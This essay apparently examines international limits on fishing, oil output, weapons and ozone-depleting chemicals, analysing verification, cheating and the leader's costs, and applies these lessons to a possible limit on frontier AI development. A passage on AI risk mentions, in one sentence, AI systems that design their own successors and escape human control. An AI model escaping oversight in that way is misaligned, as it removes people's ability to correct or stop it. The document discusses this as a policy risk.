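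The UK Government's *Agreed Record of Fisheries Consultations* (2025) gives the four parties' shares before and after they transferred quota to each other. The last two columns are calculated from those shares and the ICES catch figures.

| | Share before transfers | Share after transfers | 2026 quota, tonnes | Change from 2024 catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 28.24% | 26.40% | 78,900 | −68% |
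| Britain | 25.36% | 30.55% | 91,300 | −60% |
| Faroe Islands | 13.35% | 12.00% | 35,900 | −50% |
| Iceland | 12.50% | 10.50% | 31,400 | −65% |

Norway had the biggest catch of the four in 2024 and took the biggest reduction. The transfers are a side payment in fish. Fiskerforum reported that Britain ended up with about 15,500 tonnes more than its initial share, and that Norway kept the right to catch much of its mackerel in British waters. Their side agreement applies only while neither country changes its initial share (Scottish Government 2025). As with the sealskins, each side can stop delivering if the other breaks the agreement.

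The deal left out the EU, Greenland and Russia. The four parties' shares total 79.45%, which the European industry considered too high to leave room for its claim. Baird Maritime's *Europeche slams new EU mackerel agreement for rewarding overfishing* (2025) reports the industry's complaint that countries with inflated quotas had profited from them. Iceland's rise from almost no catch to a recognized eighth of the total in 20 years supports this complaint. The EU kept its provisional limit in line with the scientific advice, so it held back more than its rivals while they were still arguing over shares.

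World Fishing (2025) reported that the deal would hold the coastal states' combined quotas to about 107.5% of the agreed limit, instead of almost 118%. Russia, which fishes mostly in international waters, set itself a separate quota of 67,548 tonnes for 2026. Including it brings the total to about 130% of the limit, more than twice what ICES had advised.

European officials accused Russia of raising its quota to 22.5% of the total, almost five times its share in 2004. But Russia caught 84,526 tonnes in 2024, so its new quota was about a fifth below that catch. Its share rose because it cut much less than the others.

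In June 2026 the other members of the North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission (NEAFC), which regulates fishing in the region's international waters, voted to cap Russia's mackerel catch in those waters at 1,495 tonnes, or 0.5% of the four-party limit. Russia objected, so the others agreed that they would neither refuel Russian ships carrying more mackerel than the cap allows nor take fish from them at sea. The EU, Britain and Iceland also closed their ports to these ships. The EU had already turned some ships away before the NEAFC rules took effect on August 28, according to The Brussels Times' *EU-led restrictions slash Russian mackerel catch limits in tough new crackdown* (2026).

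The scientific advice for 2027 doubled to 352,938 tonnes. *Industry welcomes mackerel stock increase* (Strong, 2026) quotes a Scottish industry leader who thought this vindicated the higher limit for 2026. That seems unlikely, because ICES had forecast that choosing the higher limit instead of the one it advised would change the 2026 spawning stock by only about 20,000 tonnes. Its latest estimate of that stock is 3.2 million tonnes, nearly half a million above the forecast. Better survival of young fish or revised data would more easily explain the difference.

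In October the six coastal governments, including the EU and Greenland, accepted the new total but still could not agree on how to divide it, according to Fishnews' *По атлантической скумбрии назначили общую квоту*. NEAFC adopted the same total in November and allowed Russia 1,765 tonnes, with sanctions if it catches more. Russia voted against this, as Fishnews' *НЕАФК дала рекомендации по промыслу на 2027 год* reports.

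The Faroes have since agreed to let Russia catch 4,959 tonnes of mackerel in 2027 in return for cod, haddock and other fishing rights in Russian waters, according to Local.fo's *Faroese Barents Sea catch quotas to rise in 2027 under new* (2026). A swap like this need not increase the total catch if the Faroes take Russia's mackerel out of their own share. It gives Russia fishing rights it could lose, which the port closures alone don't, but it also weakens the common front against Russia.

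### A limit before anyone leads

In 2018 nine countries and the EU agreed not to start commercial fishing in the international waters of the central Arctic Ocean. The signatories include Russia, the United States and China, as well as Japan and South Korea, which have large distant-water fleets. Ice had kept fishing ships out, but it was melting. The ban took effect in 2021 and lasts 16 years, with automatic five-year extensions unless a party objects. The parties are studying which fish live there and whether anyone could catch them sustainably.

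Nobody had to scrap a ship or give up a catch, and there was no catch history to argue about. The parties didn't know who would gain most from fishing there, or whether there was anything worth catching. That made the agreement easy to sign, but the parties haven't yet had a strong reason to break it. If scientists find a valuable stock, the countries with the best-equipped fleets will have more reason to object to an extension.

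### How governments check catches

Observers on board can record what a crew catches, but only if they are independent. Soviet whaling fleets killed about 180,000 more whales than they reported, mostly between the late 1940s and the early 1970s. Soviet inspectors sailed with the fleets but did not expose the fraud. The fraud became much harder after 1972, when whaling countries began to exchange observers. Observers are expensive, and some tuna fisheries are required to have them for only 5% of fishing effort. Cameras are cheaper, and Britain will require electronic monitoring on mackerel boats and similar vessels in its waters from 2027.

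Many governments also require large fishing vessels to report their positions by satellite. In 2024 Fernando Paolo and colleagues compared satellite images with public tracking signals and found that about three-quarters of the world's industrial fishing vessels did not appear in the public data. Some of those vessels report privately to their own governments. Tracking can show that a boat entered a closed area, but not how much fish it caught.

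Port inspectors can weigh the catch and compare it with the ship's logbook, but this works badly if the people doing the weighing take part in the fraud. In the early 2000s, Scottish skippers landed tens of millions of pounds' worth of undeclared mackerel and herring with the help of hidden scales at processing plants. Ships can also avoid inspection by moving fish to another vessel at sea. Russian vessels do this more than 100 times a year in NEAFC's area without proper monitoring, according to a European Commission statement in Perishable News' *The European Commission Welcomes NEAFC Measures on Mackerel* (2026).

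The main problem in the recent mackerel dispute was that the national quotas added up to too much. Governments mostly kept to the quotas they had announced, and the total catch stayed below the sum of those quotas every year from 2019 to 2024, so better inspection could not have fixed the problem.

Trade measures put pressure on governments as well as on individual ships. The EU can ban seafood from countries that fail to control illegal fishing. In 2013 it banned Faroese herring and mackerel after the Faroes set themselves a much larger herring quota, and it lifted the ban a year later when they reduced that quota. By then, the Faroes had won a much larger share of the mackerel than before the dispute, so the sanctions did not remove the reward for overfishing.

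Buyers can apply pressure too. The Marine Stewardship Council, whose label tells shoppers that seafood is sustainable, no longer certifies any of the region's mackerel, herring or blue whiting fisheries. Fishnews reports that, by the council's count, catches of the three stocks exceeded scientific advice by about 7.5 million tonnes in a decade. Losing the label also hurts careful fleets, because certification depends on the condition of the whole stock.

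## Finding and answering a breach

A leader that signs a limit gives something up now and relies on its rivals to keep their promises later. The fourth premise of the case for refusing is that the leader would discover a breach, or answer it, too late. In the mackerel dispute, governments mostly announced their oversized quotas. Military rivals have more reason to hide their actions, so weapons treaties are a harder test.

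### What outsiders can see

Battleships took years to build, usually in the open. The British Admiralty saw no need for inspectors to count them, because spies and newspapers would soon report any new one. Spies might miss a ship that was slightly over its tonnage limit, but a small excess mattered little. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this is why the great powers managed to limit large warships between the world wars but never agreed to limit armies or air forces. A factory that built airliners could switch to bombers, and a country with conscription could quickly call up trained men.

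Satellites later helped rivals detect missile silos, as spies had helped them detect battleships. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, when the Soviets refused the inspections the Americans wanted. SALT I succeeded in 1972 without inspectors. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, but the missiles had also become easier to recognize. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its space program and its long-range missiles. By the end of the decade it was putting the missiles in underground silos, which looked nothing like a space center.

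Seismometers can record underground nuclear tests from thousands of kilometers away. The monitoring network for the 1996 test-ban treaty is designed to have 170 seismic stations, and it detected North Korea's first test in 2006, which yielded less than a kiloton. Much smaller explosions are harder to tell from earthquakes and mining blasts, especially if a large cavity muffles the shock. This is why outsiders can't easily settle the American accusation that China carried out a small test in 2020. The treaty would let members demand an on-site inspection, but it hasn't taken effect.

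Satellites also have trouble tracking missiles on trucks, which can move at night, and they can't show how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone. Limits on mobile missiles or on warheads work much better with inspectors.

### Inspectors at the factory gate

The INF Treaty covered small, mobile missiles. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time. The Soviets refused, and American officials eventually decided they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because it would have let Soviet inspectors near stealth technology, radar and sensitive industrial processes.

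The 1987 treaty was more selective. Each side gave the other a list of its missiles, launchers and bases, and updated the list when it moved or destroyed any of them. Inspectors checked the lists, watched the destruction and could visit listed sites at short notice. Each country also stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah. Votkinsk still made a permitted long-range missile that partly resembled a banned one, so the Americans used a sensor that could tell whether a departing missile was the banned type without revealing the rest of its design.

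Soviet leaders had meanwhile concluded that their generals opposed inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military strength. Mikhail Gorbachev had only recently taken power. New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026) summarizes Vaynman's later argument that political uncertainty, such as a change of leader, can make arms control possible.

New START used similar methods for long-range weapons. The United States and Russia exchanged figures on their missiles, launchers and bombers twice a year and notified each other of changes in between. Each could inspect the other up to 18 times a year, ten times at bases with deployed weapons and eight times at sites with only non-deployed ones. At a missile base, inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads, which the host covered to hide their design.

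A few checks like this can expose a large breach. Suppose a country has put extra warheads on 20 of its 100 missiles. One random check has a 20% chance of finding an overloaded missile, and ten checks have an 89% chance of finding at least one. If the country has overloaded only five missiles, ten checks have a 40% chance. Small breaches are easier to hide, but they give the cheater less of an advantage.

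### When inspection reveals too much

Coe and Vaynman model two states, one of which could arm in secret while the other watches. If the watching state catches a breach, the deal ends and the two may return to an arms race or go to war. The state that could arm keeps the agreement if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here δ is how much it values the next round compared with the present one, on a scale from 0 to 1. λ is the chance that one round of secret arming succeeds, and τ is the chance that the other state notices an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the total the deal saves the two states. G is how much better off the cheater would be if it succeeded than if the other state caught and punished it, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the most the cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

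Suppose δ is 0.9, λ is 0.3, S is 2 and k is 0.1. The other state then needs at least a 56% chance of noticing a failed attempt if G is 5, but only 35% if G is 4. This is why Coe and Vaynman think a limit of 100 nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a complete ban. A few hidden weapons change the balance much less when both sides already have 100.

Inspectors can also learn things that would help their own side in a war. Suppose each surprise visit a year adds 10 percentage points to the chance of detection, but more than five visits would reveal enough about a country's defenses to make attacking it attractive. The two governments could then agree to a deal that needs four visits but not to one that needs six, even if both would have honored it. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*,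 consider it the central political challenge for some agreements on AI.

Without the trade-off, a workable deal always exists in the model, however tempting it is to cheat. The watching state could demand perfect monitoring and see any breach as it began. Even if it responded slowly, it would be no worse off than without a deal, because its rival would have armed anyway. This is a serious objection to the fourth premise, but it assumes that the deal hasn't weakened the watching state. A leader that has scrapped ships or let its follower catch up can't return to where it would have been without the deal.

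Iraq's government faced an extreme form of the trade-off after the 1991 Gulf War. It had suspended its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programs by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. But it kept obstructing inspections, especially of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the office that had hidden the weapons programs and guarded Saddam. The United States was trying to have Saddam overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, though a government may also refuse inspectors because it fears what else they would see. The United States invaded in 2003.

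Inspection is riskier for a leader if its lead is in quality. Inspectors from the less advanced side may learn how to build a better radar, while their counterparts find less worth copying. A 1951 CIA report similarly argued that more thorough inspections under disarmament proposals would make Soviet concealment harder but expose more American secrets. Inspection is less of a problem for a leader that is ahead in numbers if satellites already show those numbers.

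Weak countries also have secrets to protect from inspectors. Britain opposed inspections between the wars partly because its stocks of war material were dangerously low. France was counting on British help against Germany, and British ministers feared inspectors would reveal the "bareness of the cupboard". Khrushchev had a similar worry about inspectors in the Soviet Union. The United States had a free press and published much more about its forces than the Soviet Union did. It therefore had less to hide and usually pressed harder for inspections, even when it was ahead. The trade-off therefore hurts the leader most when its lead rests on know-how that is still secret and easy to copy.

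### Weapons that look like ordinary technology

Inspectors have to look more closely when the military version of a technology resembles the civilian one. They also learn more that is unrelated to the treaty when a technology is used throughout the economy and the armed forces.

| | Few other uses | Many other uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military version easy to recognize | Long-range missiles since about 1970: limits that satellites could check | Warships: limits that spies could check |
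| Military version hard to recognize | Nuclear fuel plants: limits with close inspection | Anti-satellite weapons since about 1970: no limits on building them |

A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so outsiders need to know what happens inside. Because nuclear plants are mostly separate from the rest of a country's industry and armed forces, inspectors who visit them learn little about either. That helped countries without nuclear weapons accept international inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

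Spacecraft are much harder to limit. One that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also damage it. By the late 1970s the superpowers depended on satellites for surveillance and navigation, and inspections would have revealed a great deal about them. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed several times between 1978 and 1989. At one point the Soviets wanted to count the American space shuttle as a weapon. Poor relations also hurt the talks, but the two governments still signed a missile treaty in 1979 while the anti-satellite talks were making no progress.

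### How long a cheater can gain

Detecting a breach helps only if the response leaves the cheater worse off than if it had complied. In the simplest model of repeated cooperation, a party that complies gets c in every round. If it cheats, it gets a larger amount, d, in that round, but the others then stop cooperating for good, and it gets p, which is less than c, in every later round.

Each later round counts for δ times as much as the one before. Complying forever is therefore worth c + δc + δ²c and so on, which adds up to c/(1 − δ). Cheating is worth d + δp/(1 − δ). Complying is at least as good if

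c/(1 − δ) ≥ d + δp/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives c ≥ d − δ(d − p), which rearranges to

δ ≥ (d − c)/(d − p)

The numerator is what the cheater gains in the first round, and the denominator is how far its payoff falls afterward. If the others need n rounds to discover the breach, the cheater gets d in each of those rounds, and the condition becomes δⁿ ≥ (d − c)/(d − p). The table applies this condition to a leader and a follower with different payoffs.

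| | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Complying (c) | 10 | 10 |
| Cheating (d) | 16 | 13 |
| After the others respond (p) | 8 | 4 |
| Lowest δ if discovery takes one round | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| Lowest δ if discovery takes two rounds | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| Lowest δ if discovery takes four rounds | 0.93 | 0.76 |

With these numbers, the leader has less reason to comply than the followers do, because it gains more by cheating and loses less when the race resumes. So followers have good reason to want the leader inspected too. Both are less likely to comply when detection is slow and more likely to when punishment is harsher, as Saudi Arabia understood when it answered overproduction with a price war.

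All of this assumes that the injured party can still punish the cheater. If a successful breach puts the follower permanently ahead, so that it gets 15 in every later round instead of 4, it does better by cheating at any value of δ. If the breach has only a 25% chance of putting it permanently ahead, the follower's average payoff in later rounds is 6.75, and it needs a δ of at least 0.48 to comply. At 50%, it needs a δ of at least 0.86. Above about 55%, the follower does better by cheating however patient it is.

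The chance that one breach settles the contest depends largely on how long the other parties have to respond. For the American and Russian nuclear arsenals, that chance has been close to zero for decades, because each country keeps submarines at sea that would survive an attack and could retaliate, even if the other country had a few hundred extra warheads.

### The end of the INF Treaty

The INF Treaty's inspections ended in 2001, after 13 years. In July 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned ground-launched cruise missile. American intelligence officials later said they thought Russia had disguised the missile by testing it in two ways that each looked legal on its own. Russia first tested it over long distances from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft, and then over less than 500 kilometers from a mobile launcher.

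Russia denied the violation and accused the United States of installing missile-defense launchers in Romania that could also fire banned cruise missiles. The United States denied this. For several years it responded to the Russian violation with complaints, sanctions on two Russian companies and research on a missile of its own, while Russia deployed its missile. In February 2019 the United States gave six months' notice, and in August it left the treaty. Later that month it tested a ground-launched cruise missile that the treaty would have prohibited.

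The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that Washington is typically reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. The five years between the public accusation and the exit support this, as does the number of other disputes. Weaver (2026), in *Is extending the New START limits in the US national security interest?*, counts at least nine arms control agreements that Russia has violated since Vladimir Putin became president.

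But the United States didn't have a good response either. Leaving the treaty freed Russia to build as many of the missiles as it liked, and would hurt Russia only if the Americans then stationed missiles within range of it. In the follower's example above, weakening the punishment by raising its payoff from 4 to 9 raises the lowest workable δ from 0.33 to 0.75. The United States also had another reason to leave, which was that China had never joined the treaty and had built a large force of missiles that the two signatories were not allowed to have.

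The Russian missile did not settle anything militarily, so the Americans still had time to respond when they discovered it.

### New START after the inspectors left

American and Russian inspectors stopped visiting each other's bases in 2020 because of the pandemic, and the visits never resumed. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, Russia stopped sending data and notifications and said it would resume only if the United States ended its support for Ukraine. Moscow also wanted Britain and France in future arms control talks.

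The United States stopped sending its own data and notifications but did not exceed the weapons limits. This was more proportionate than leaving the treaty, because it withheld what Russia had withheld and kept the rest of the agreement in place. American officials later assessed that Russia was probably close to the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads for much of 2024 and may have exceeded it slightly for part of the year. They could still make this assessment without inspectors, but its wording suggests they were much less certain than before.

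Independent estimates are higher. Fakti.bg's *Russia increases the number of nuclear warheads ready for launch* reports that the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put deployed warheads in January 2026 at 1,796 for Russia and about 1,770 for the United States. Neither figure proves a breach, because the institute counts bombs and missiles stored at bomber bases, while the treaty counted each bomber as a single warhead. But the Russian estimate had risen from 1,588 in 2022, while the American one had not increased.

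In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's main limits for a year after the treaty expired, without verification, if the United States did the same. President Trump said it sounded like a good idea, but the United States never formally replied. The treaty expired on February 5, 2026. Six days later Russia's foreign minister said that Moscow would observe the limits only as long as Washington did (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*).

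The Federation of American Scientists has estimated how many warheads each country could add to its existing missiles and bombers.

| Weapons | United States | Russia | Time the United States would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | up to 400 more | about 400 more | Several years to refill 50 empty silos |
| Submarine missiles | 400 to 500 more | 200 to 300 more | Many months |
| Bombers | up to 800 available | hundreds | Days or weeks for weapons already at the bases |

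A country could therefore start a breakout quickly but would need months or years to complete it, and the other country could add warheads too. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American team that negotiated New START, warned senators that Russia might add warheads faster than the United States. Even so, submarines would give the slower country time to catch up.

The loss of information may matter more than the loss of ceilings. Without inspections and data exchanges, military planners are more likely to assume the worst about what the other side has added. Albertson (2026) argues that a new treaty should focus on inspections and information sharing instead of numerical limits. Such a treaty would avoid much of the leader penalty, since nobody would have to give up a weapon, but it would do nothing to stop an open arms race.

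The American government wants a broader treaty that includes China and covers Russia's short-range nuclear weapons. China has refused to join, saying its arsenal is far smaller than the American and Russian ones. It has about 620 warheads, and the Pentagon expects it to have more than 1,000 by 2030. A treaty between only the United States and Russia would leave China, whose arsenal is growing fastest, free to catch up. In March 2026 the Trump administration announced a review of whether to build a larger and more varied arsenal, according to Adevărul's *Arsenalul nuclear al SUA, din nou în discuție*.

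Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (Straits Times, 2026) reports that they committed to "strategic stability" in a joint declaration. *'No winners in nuclear war'* (Hilotin, 2026) reports that they also promised talks on reducing nuclear risks but set no deadline or format. New START still has no successor.

### The Montreal Protocol: a limit that leaders could profit from

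The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. It first required rich countries to halve their use by the late 1990s. Later amendments required a complete phase-out.

Members agreed not to trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and later extended the ban to products that contained them, such as refrigerators. Staying out therefore cost more as membership grew. Suppose joining costs a country 5, and each 1% of the world market inside the agreement costs an outsider 0.1 in lost trade. The country refuses when 30% of the market is inside, because staying out costs only 3, but joins when 70% is inside and staying out costs 7. The drafters helped the agreement get past this kind of tipping point by delaying its start until countries with at least two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it. Under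 OPEC+, by contrast, a country that leaves still gets the higher price and can sell as much as it likes.

Poorer countries got ten more years to comply, and in 1990 the members created a fund to pay the extra cost of switching. Its first three-year budget was $160 million, with another $80 million if China and India joined. Both joined within two years. Because the money went to particular projects, such as converting a refrigerator factory, the donors could check what they were paying for, and a country that stopped cooperating could lose later grants.

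DuPont, an American firm, led the industry and made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. It had fought regulation for years, but in 1986 it supported an international limit, and in 1988 it promised to stop making CFCs. Scientific evidence of the damage had become much stronger by then. DuPont also had commercial reasons. CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue, and it had the research staff to develop substitutes, which cost more and would hardly sell while CFCs were still available. An international limit also wouldn't hand its customers to foreign rivals, as a limit in the United States alone would have.

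Suppose the leading company sells 25 of the 100 units on the market at a profit of $1 each. A ban then shrinks the market to 60 units because the substitute is more expensive. Few companies can make the substitute, and the leader sells 24 units of it at a profit of $3 each, so its profit rises from $25 to $72. The limit takes nothing from the leader, so the first premise fails, and the rest of the argument fails with it. DuPont could not be sure of this result in 1987, because nobody had yet finished developing substitutes for many of the main uses. The example also assumes that the company that leads in the old product expects to lead in the new one.

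Members of the Montreal Protocol have handled breaches with both pressure and help. In 1995 Russia admitted that it could not stop making CFCs on time. The other members restricted its exports, and foreign donors paid to close its CFC factories, which stopped production by the end of 2000.

A secret breach took longer to find, more than five years. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, when they should have been falling. The evidence came from air samples at remote stations, so no country had to admit inspectors. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, where foam makers were among the suspects. The Chinese government tightened enforcement, and by 2019 global emissions had dropped back to roughly their earlier level. Despite the delay, the illegal producers had gained only some cheap sales,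 and the government could still shut them down.

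## How AI development differs from fish, oil and warheads

A developer that secretly broke a limit on AI might gain a lasting lead, unlike the companies that broke the CFC ban, because it could use its better AI to make further advances. The table compares AI with fishing, oil and arms, and the last column gives each feature's effect on the leader penalty in AI.

| Feature | Fish | Oil | Weapons | AI | Effect on the AI leader's penalty |
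|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint benefit | Recovered stock | Higher price | Less spending, lower risk of war | Lower risk of disaster, of disputed size | Can outweigh it |
| What the limit covers | Yearly catch | Daily output | Mostly stocks, sometimes progress | Progress | Raises it |
| Substitutes | Other species or waters | Other fuels and sellers | Weapons outside the treaty | Better algorithms | Lowers it over time |
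| Time followers need to match the leader | Varies | Depends on geology | Years | Months | Smaller lead to lose, but quickly lost |
| Other uses for the equipment | Some | Few | Few for missiles | Many | Lowers it if only training stops |
| Effect of today's gains on tomorrow's | Fewer fish | Less oil left | Smaller gains near physical limits | Possibly faster gains | Raises it |
| Concentration | Many fleets | About 20 countries, one dominant | Two superpowers | A few companies, mostly in two countries | Raises it, but eases bargaining |
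| Growth of capacity during a limit | Slow | Slow | Slow | About threefold a year | Lowers it for whoever has most chips |

### A benefit that is hard to measure

Oil ministers can watch the price after a cut, and scientists survey the mackerel every year, but nobody can directly measure the main benefit of limiting AI. That benefit is a lower risk of disaster, for example from AI systems that design their own successors and escape human control. Opinions about the risk differ enormously. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi argues that if such systems arrive as soon as current trends suggest, they will probably kill everyone. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* reports that China's leaders mostly don't believe in superintelligence and are prepared to stay a year or two behind.

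An AI disaster would hurt the leader and followers alike, so averting one doesn't change how much more the leader gives up by slowing down. It can make slowing down worthwhile for the leader, but only if the leader believes the danger is real.

An AI limit would also stop progress itself, as the nuclear test moratoria did. Unlike an oil producer, which keeps the barrels it holds back, a developer that restarts its research after a pause may find that others have caught up.

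### Better algorithms loosen a limit on compute

Developers train a model by running enormous numbers of calculations, known as compute, on specialized chips. More compute generally produces a more capable model, so a cap on compute is the nearest equivalent to a fishing quota. But developers keep finding ways to do more with the same compute. The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. The company says K3 is about 2.5 times as efficient at turning extra compute and data into capability as Kimi K2, which came out a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world's largest open-weight AI model*.

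Suppose a treaty caps each training run at 100 units of compute and everyone's methods improve by 2.5 times a year. A run of 100 units would then achieve as much after one year as 250 units would have at the start, and as much after two years as 625. To hold capability steady, the treaty would have to lower the cap to 40 units after one year and 16 after two. The rate of 2.5 is Moonshot's figure for its own models, so the pace for the whole field could be quite different. Progress would slow if the cap also covered experiments, because finding better algorithms takes a lot of compute, as Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, points out.

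A limit could instead apply to the models. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposed common limits based partly on perplexity. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of a text, and perplexity measures how badly it predicts. The logarithm of perplexity on OpenAI's own code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and it has now fallen below 0.8. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that it fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A limit on perplexity would account for better algorithms as well as extra chips.

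But developers can also improve a model after pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi notes that OpenAI's pretraining scores hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Nearly all of the company's progress in that time came from later stages, such as training models to reason at length before answering, so a perplexity limit would have missed it. OpenAI acknowledges the problem and wants other measurements too. Kaplan (2026) responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing Anthropic's own curve, and agrees that a complete system would have to make up for the measure's weaknesses.

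The naval treaties had a similar problem when they capped battleships and the navies built cruisers instead. Substitutes like these make a limit easier for the leader to accept, because the leader can keep improving, but they make it less effective against the shared danger.

### How far behind the followers are

The best evidence on how quickly followers catch up comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The strongest ones are Chinese, so their lag is also a rough measure of how far China is behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag by taking an open model's score on a general index and finding when a publicly available closed model first reached it.

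The research group Epoch AI lists several of its own estimates in *Open-weight models*. Britain's AI Security Institute tested models' hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox, compared how long a task models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

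| What the test covers | Date (2026) | Lag of open models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability, best Chinese open model | December | 93 days | Raschka |
| General ability, best American open model | December | 177 days | Raschka |
| General ability, average since January | May | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Length of tasks | September | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | September | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
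| Cybersecurity | July | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Cybersecurity | October | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

The lags differ partly because followers are better at some things than others. Coding is a likely strength. The AI newsletter Interconnects notes that there is plenty of public code to learn from and that computers can check the results automatically. Followers also use distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Kimi K3 came close to the best American models on popular tests but did much worse in cybersecurity and mathematics, and The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* suggests distillation as a possible reason.

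The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. AISI estimated four months for narrow hacking tasks and nearly seven for a long simulated attack on a company network.

The measured lag also depends on the date of the comparison. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released it on November 4 and 93 days behind on December 3, only because 29 days had passed. All these comparisons leave out models that companies use internally but haven't released, so the real lead is probably longer.

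Even so, the lead is short compared with the four years the Soviet Union took to match the first American atomic bomb. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the United States has about ten times as much compute as China, and that this should give it a lead of one to two years. If so, the followers have made up much of the difference in other ways. Anthropic attributes this to distillation and loopholes in chip export controls. It has a commercial interest in tighter controls, but it also credits the talent of Chinese researchers.

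A short lag gives the leader less to lose, but the leader could lose it quickly. If a treaty capped everyone at the leader's present level and the followers kept their current pace, their best models would match the leader's within months. That would hurt others too. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare by using the best closed models to fix software before anyone can download equally capable ones.

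### What happens to the chips during a pause

A trawler in port earns nothing, but a data center that stops training new models can still serve customers. Demand is strong enough to make this valuable. In July, Wiblin reported in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that the cost of renting an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, had risen by 50% since December. In the earlier example of idle investment, the leader lost 0.9 on each unit it gave up. If the leader can use the same equipment to serve customers and earn 0.7 per unit after running costs, it loses only 0.2.

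The chips can also do safety research. Anthropic gave a team of AI agents an open problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that two human researchers closed about 23% of the performance gap between the two models in a week, while the agents closed 97% using about $18,000 worth of compute. The method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models, but the experiment shows how a company could use its existing AI during a pause. A limit that shut down the chips would stop this work and leave the leader with far more idle investment. Wiblin estimated that big technology companies were on course to spend about $600 billion on AI equipment and buildings in 2026.

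Compute would keep growing under a limit that covered only training. The world's AI computing capacity doubles about every seven months, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Wiblin cites, which means it grows 3.3 times in a year and almost 11 times in two. Goldstein's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* gives growth of more than 300% a year, which, taken literally, means capacity more than quadruples. Growth may slow, because the number of machines that print the most advanced chips is increasing by only about 20% a year.

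Suppose the leader has 100 units of compute, the follower has 10, and both stocks grow 3.3-fold during a one-year pause in training. The leader ends the year with 330 units and the follower with 33. The ratio is still 10 to 1, but the leader's surplus has grown from 90 units to 297. The country with the most chips therefore gives up less than it seems to, because it can train a much larger model as soon as the pause ends.

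The follower would have good reason to worry about chip purchases. Buying chips would not break the agreement, just as the Soviet test preparations did not break the nuclear moratorium, and a party that had bought them for two years could advance a long way before anyone reacted.

### Does AI now speed up AI research?

A lasting halt to nuclear tests would favor the leader because progress slows near physical limits. An AI freeze could instead hurt the leader. If better models speed up research, a developer that is slightly ahead may pull further ahead, and a freeze would prevent that.

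Anthropic reports that its AI, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026. In the second quarter, its typical engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with AI as without it. Anthropic thinks both multiples overstate the real gain.

Coding is only part of research. Suppose it takes half of a project's time and becomes eight times as fast. The project then takes 0.5 + 0.5/8 = 0.56 of the original time, so it goes about 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the project would only go twice as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

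Deciding what to try next is harder to automate. Anthropic collected 129 moments when its researchers had made a poor choice and asked its models to suggest a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. When the researcher's choice had been good, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

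The nonprofit evaluator METR investigated Anthropic with access to internal data. According to thezvi, METR estimated that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, and that AI's own work probably caused most of the acceleration. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

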